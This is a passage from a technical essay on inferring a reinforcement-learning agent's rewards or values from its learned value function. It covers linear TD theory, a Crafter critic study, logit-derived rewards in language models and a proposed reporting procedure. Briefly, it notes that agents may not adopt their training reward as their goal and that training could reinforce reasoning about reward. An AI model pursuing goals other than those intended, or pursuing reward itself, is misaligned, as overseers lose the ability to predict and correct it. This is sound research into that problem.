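There are good objections to calling the value function the agent's values. Value estimates are forecasts, which can change when the agent learns a fact. If Miriam discovered that the vaccine didn't work, she would stop valuing it, but her underlying aims would be the same. For this reason, De Font-Reaulx distinguishes a person's values from the reward function that generates them. Knowing why someone values an outcome helps to predict what they will value next. Byrnes himself expects learned desires to be somewhat inconsistent, so that a plan may look attractive when described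 one way and unattractive when described another. An agent may therefore have no single list of values.

Turner's argument is also incomplete, as he acknowledged, because he hadn't analysed agents that begin as pretrained language models. Such a model has a concept of reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training could reinforce reasoning about reward.

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for different things. The function that selects an agent's actions, which may be a value function, is the best guide to what the agent will do now. The reward matters more for predicting the effect of more training. The link between the reward and that function is still weak. Levine notes that agents often don't adopt their training reward as their goal, especially when deployment differs from training, and he says an important missing piece is a theory that could predict the goal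 from the training process.

### What carries over to neural networks

A network that estimates values usually ends in a linear layer, so its output is φ(s)ᵀw, where φ(s) now stands for the previous layer's activations. If the average TD update to the last layer is zero, then Aw = b holds for the network's current features. The earlier results about what can be inferred from w then apply to those features.

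The lower layers add equations of their own. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of each state's estimate with respect to each parameter of the network, and V̂ the vector of estimates. When the average update to every parameter is zero,

JᵀD(r + γPV̂ − V̂) = 0

The last layer contributes the columns of Φ to J, and the other layers contribute more columns. If J has as many independent columns as there are states, and every state receives updates, the bracket must be zero. The estimates are then exact, and an observer who knows P can recover the whole reward. A large network may therefore leave much less of the reward undetermined than a few fixed features do.

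This reasoning assumes that training has settled. In the two-state chain, after ten average updates from zero, an observer would find a weight of 0.95 and infer that r(1) + 9r(2) is about 2.65 instead of 2.8. In a network, the features may still be changing, and so may the policy that supplies the data. As a partial check, if the last layer has a constant term and the data are on-policy, the average TD error on fresh data should be close to zero once training has settled.

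A bigger network also can't distinguish states that produce the same input. If the inputs leave out part of the state, the same problem arises as in the two textbook environments, and the network learns an average over all the states that could have produced each input.

### A trained value function in Crafter

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) examined a network trained on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 whenever its health changes. It learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a policy to choose actions and a critic to estimate values.

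The researchers changed one part of an observation, such as whether the agent carried an iron pickaxe, and kept the rest fixed. They then checked whether the critic's estimates followed the order the game's rules would suggest.

| Expected pattern | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond and an iron pickaxe together give the highest estimate | 3,483 | 96% |
| Iron ore and a stone pickaxe together give the highest estimate | 6,567 | 88% |
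| A ripe plant has a higher estimate than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99% |
| A late-game inventory lowers the estimate in both early and late scenes | 10,000 | 89% |
| Visible water adds most when health and water are both low | 9,473 | 82% |

If the estimates came in random order, the diamond and iron tests would succeed a quarter of the time. The critic therefore responds to a diamond combined with the tool for mining it, not to a visible diamond alone. This is good evidence that the estimates reflect some of the environment's dynamics, but it is narrow because the diamond, iron and plant cases all come from the moment before the agent successfully collected the item.

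The estimates don't translate directly into rewards. Eating a ripe plant for the first time earns 1, but the average gap between ripe and unripe plants was 0.652, possibly in part because an unripe plant can still ripen and earn the reward later. Naderi and colleagues conclude from the inventory result that the critic has learned that the game contains a finite amount of reward. However, the agent has no memory, and a full inventory usually means that it has already collected most achievements, so a learned correlation between a full inventory and low future reward would produce the same result.

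In 69 per cent of the 10,000 test episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava. Touching lava earns no reward, though an observer might infer from this behaviour that it does. Lava ends the episode without a penalty, while staying alive can bring a net loss of reward. At the discount factor of 0.99, losing a health point now and regaining it 20 steps later gives a discounted total of −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰, or about −0.018.

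Naderi and colleagues describe states with negative value estimates as "depressed", but a negative estimate shows only that the critic predicted a negative return, which it did just before 72 per cent of the lava deaths. In PPO the critic doesn't choose the actions, so its predictions are only indirect evidence about why the agent moved. To test the explanation more directly, the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying. It stopped walking into lava and became better at the two hardest achievements.

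Each version of the agent had only one training run, and the main agent was still improving at the checkpoint the researchers studied. After ten times as much training, its success rate rose from about 31 to 42 per cent for diamonds and from 20 to 53 per cent for eating plants. Its critic was therefore estimating the values of a policy that was still changing.

### Rewards read out of language models

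When a language model generates text, the dynamics are known and deterministic. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes text generation as a decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the same text with that token added.

The model gives each possible next token a score, the logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. Several recent papers treat the logit as an action value Q(s, a) for an agent that chooses at random but favours better actions. The value V(s) is then the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all tokens, and the Bellman equation gives a reward:

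r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the result an "endogenous reward" and notes that the derivation assumes near-optimal demonstrations in the training text. *LC-ERD* (2026) makes the stronger claim that pretraining builds a reward function in the logits that captures the logical consistency of the data.

Probabilities don't determine logits. *ShiQ* (2025) points out that adding the same number to every logit in a given context leaves the probabilities unchanged. This shift does change V in that context, and therefore the rewards.

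For example, suppose a model writes two tokens, *a* or *b* each time, always with equal probability, and let γ = 1. If all its logits are 0, V is log 2, or about 0.69, before each choice and 0 at the end. An initial *a* earns a reward of −0.69, and the second token earns 0. If both logits that follow an initial *a* are raised by 5, the model writes the same texts with the same probabilities, but the initial *a* earns −5.69 and the token after it earns 5. The total is −0.69 in both cases.

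Training on text leaves these shifts undetermined, much as TD learning leaves the null space of A undetermined. On every example, the gradients with respect to the logits sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of the output layer's weight vectors if that layer shares no weights with the rest of the network. Other optimizers can change the average, but for reasons unrelated to any reward.

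As in the theorem of Cao and colleagues, the policy does not determine the value function V, so *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a normalization to make the reward unique. One choice sets V to zero everywhere. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the reward is then the logarithm of the policy's probabilities, which restates what the model does. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) uses terminal states, where the value is zero, to calibrate the offset. For a text at γ = 1, a zero value at the end helps determine the total reward but not how it is divided among the tokens.

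If γ = 1 and the value at the end is zero, the probabilities determine the difference in total reward between two complete answers to the same prompt, which equals the difference in their log-probabilities. Even this depends on how random the agent is assumed to be. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that choices alone can't distinguish small rewards with little randomness from large rewards with proportionally more.

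In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such rewards are useful. They proved that fine-tuning on example answers is equivalent, at γ = 1, to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, so a token's log-probability equals its reward plus a shaping term. They fine-tuned four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 example answers, then trained them further. The reward for each token was its log-probability under the final fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning.

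The resulting models beat their fine-tuned versions in 55 to 67 per cent of comparisons on three sets of prompts, as judged by GPT-4o. Without the halfway checkpoint, the win rate was only 40 to 51 per cent. Log-probabilities are never positive, so without that correction the training favours short answers. Putting the shaping term back also lowered the win rate by 1.8 to 8.9 percentage points, although shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal. So rewards that are equivalent in theory can produce different models in training.

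These results show that the recovered reward contains a useful training signal, but not that it represents what the models value. Fine-tuning on example answers involves no reward function, so there was no training reward to recover, only one that rationalises the models' behaviour. Li and colleagues also give an example in which a wrong digit in a calculation receives a low reward. Under their definition of reward, this means that the digit's probability rose less, or fell more, than other tokens' did in the second half of fine-tuning. The low reward may help to locate errors, but it only describes how the probabilities changed.

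### A procedure for reporting

For linear value estimates, an observer can avoid most of these mistakes by reporting every reward that fits the estimates. The following steps are a proposal based on the results above.

1. State the target: the training reward, the rationalising reward or future choices.
2. Write down the discount factor, transition matrix, features and state weighting, with the evidence for each.
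3. Check on fresh data that the average update is close to zero.
4. Compute A. Compare its rank with that of Φ, and its distance from the nearest singular matrix with the error in its estimate.
5. Report the whole set of rewards that fit, and repeat the calculation for every plausible transition matrix.
6. Claim only what holds for every reward in the set.

For example, suppose the two-state chain has γ = 0.9, the feature (1, 2), on-policy data and a final weight of 1. A is then about 0.51, so A and Φ both have rank 1, and an error of 0.01 in b would move the weight by only 0.02. The training rewards that fit this weight are those with r(1) + 9r(2) = 2.8, so at least one of the two rewards is positive, but the observer can't tell which one.

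Outside evidence can strengthen the claim. For example, the designer's notes might show that every reward lies between −1 and 1, and the observer might know that the updates fall on the states in proportions 2/11 and 9/11.

| What the observer knows about the dynamics | Possible reward in state 2 |
|---|---|
| P is known and the data are on-policy | 0.2 to 0.42 |
| P is unknown but the data are on-policy | 0.1 to 0.42 |
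| P is unknown and the data may be off-policy | 0 to 1 |

With on-policy data, the observer can infer that state 2 has a positive reward even without knowing P. The reward in state 1 can still be anything from −1 to 1. If the environment changed so that each state led only to itself, the observer couldn't predict which state the agent would prefer after relearning. An agent that kept using its present weights to choose would pick state 2, because it would still estimate the states' values as 1 and 2.
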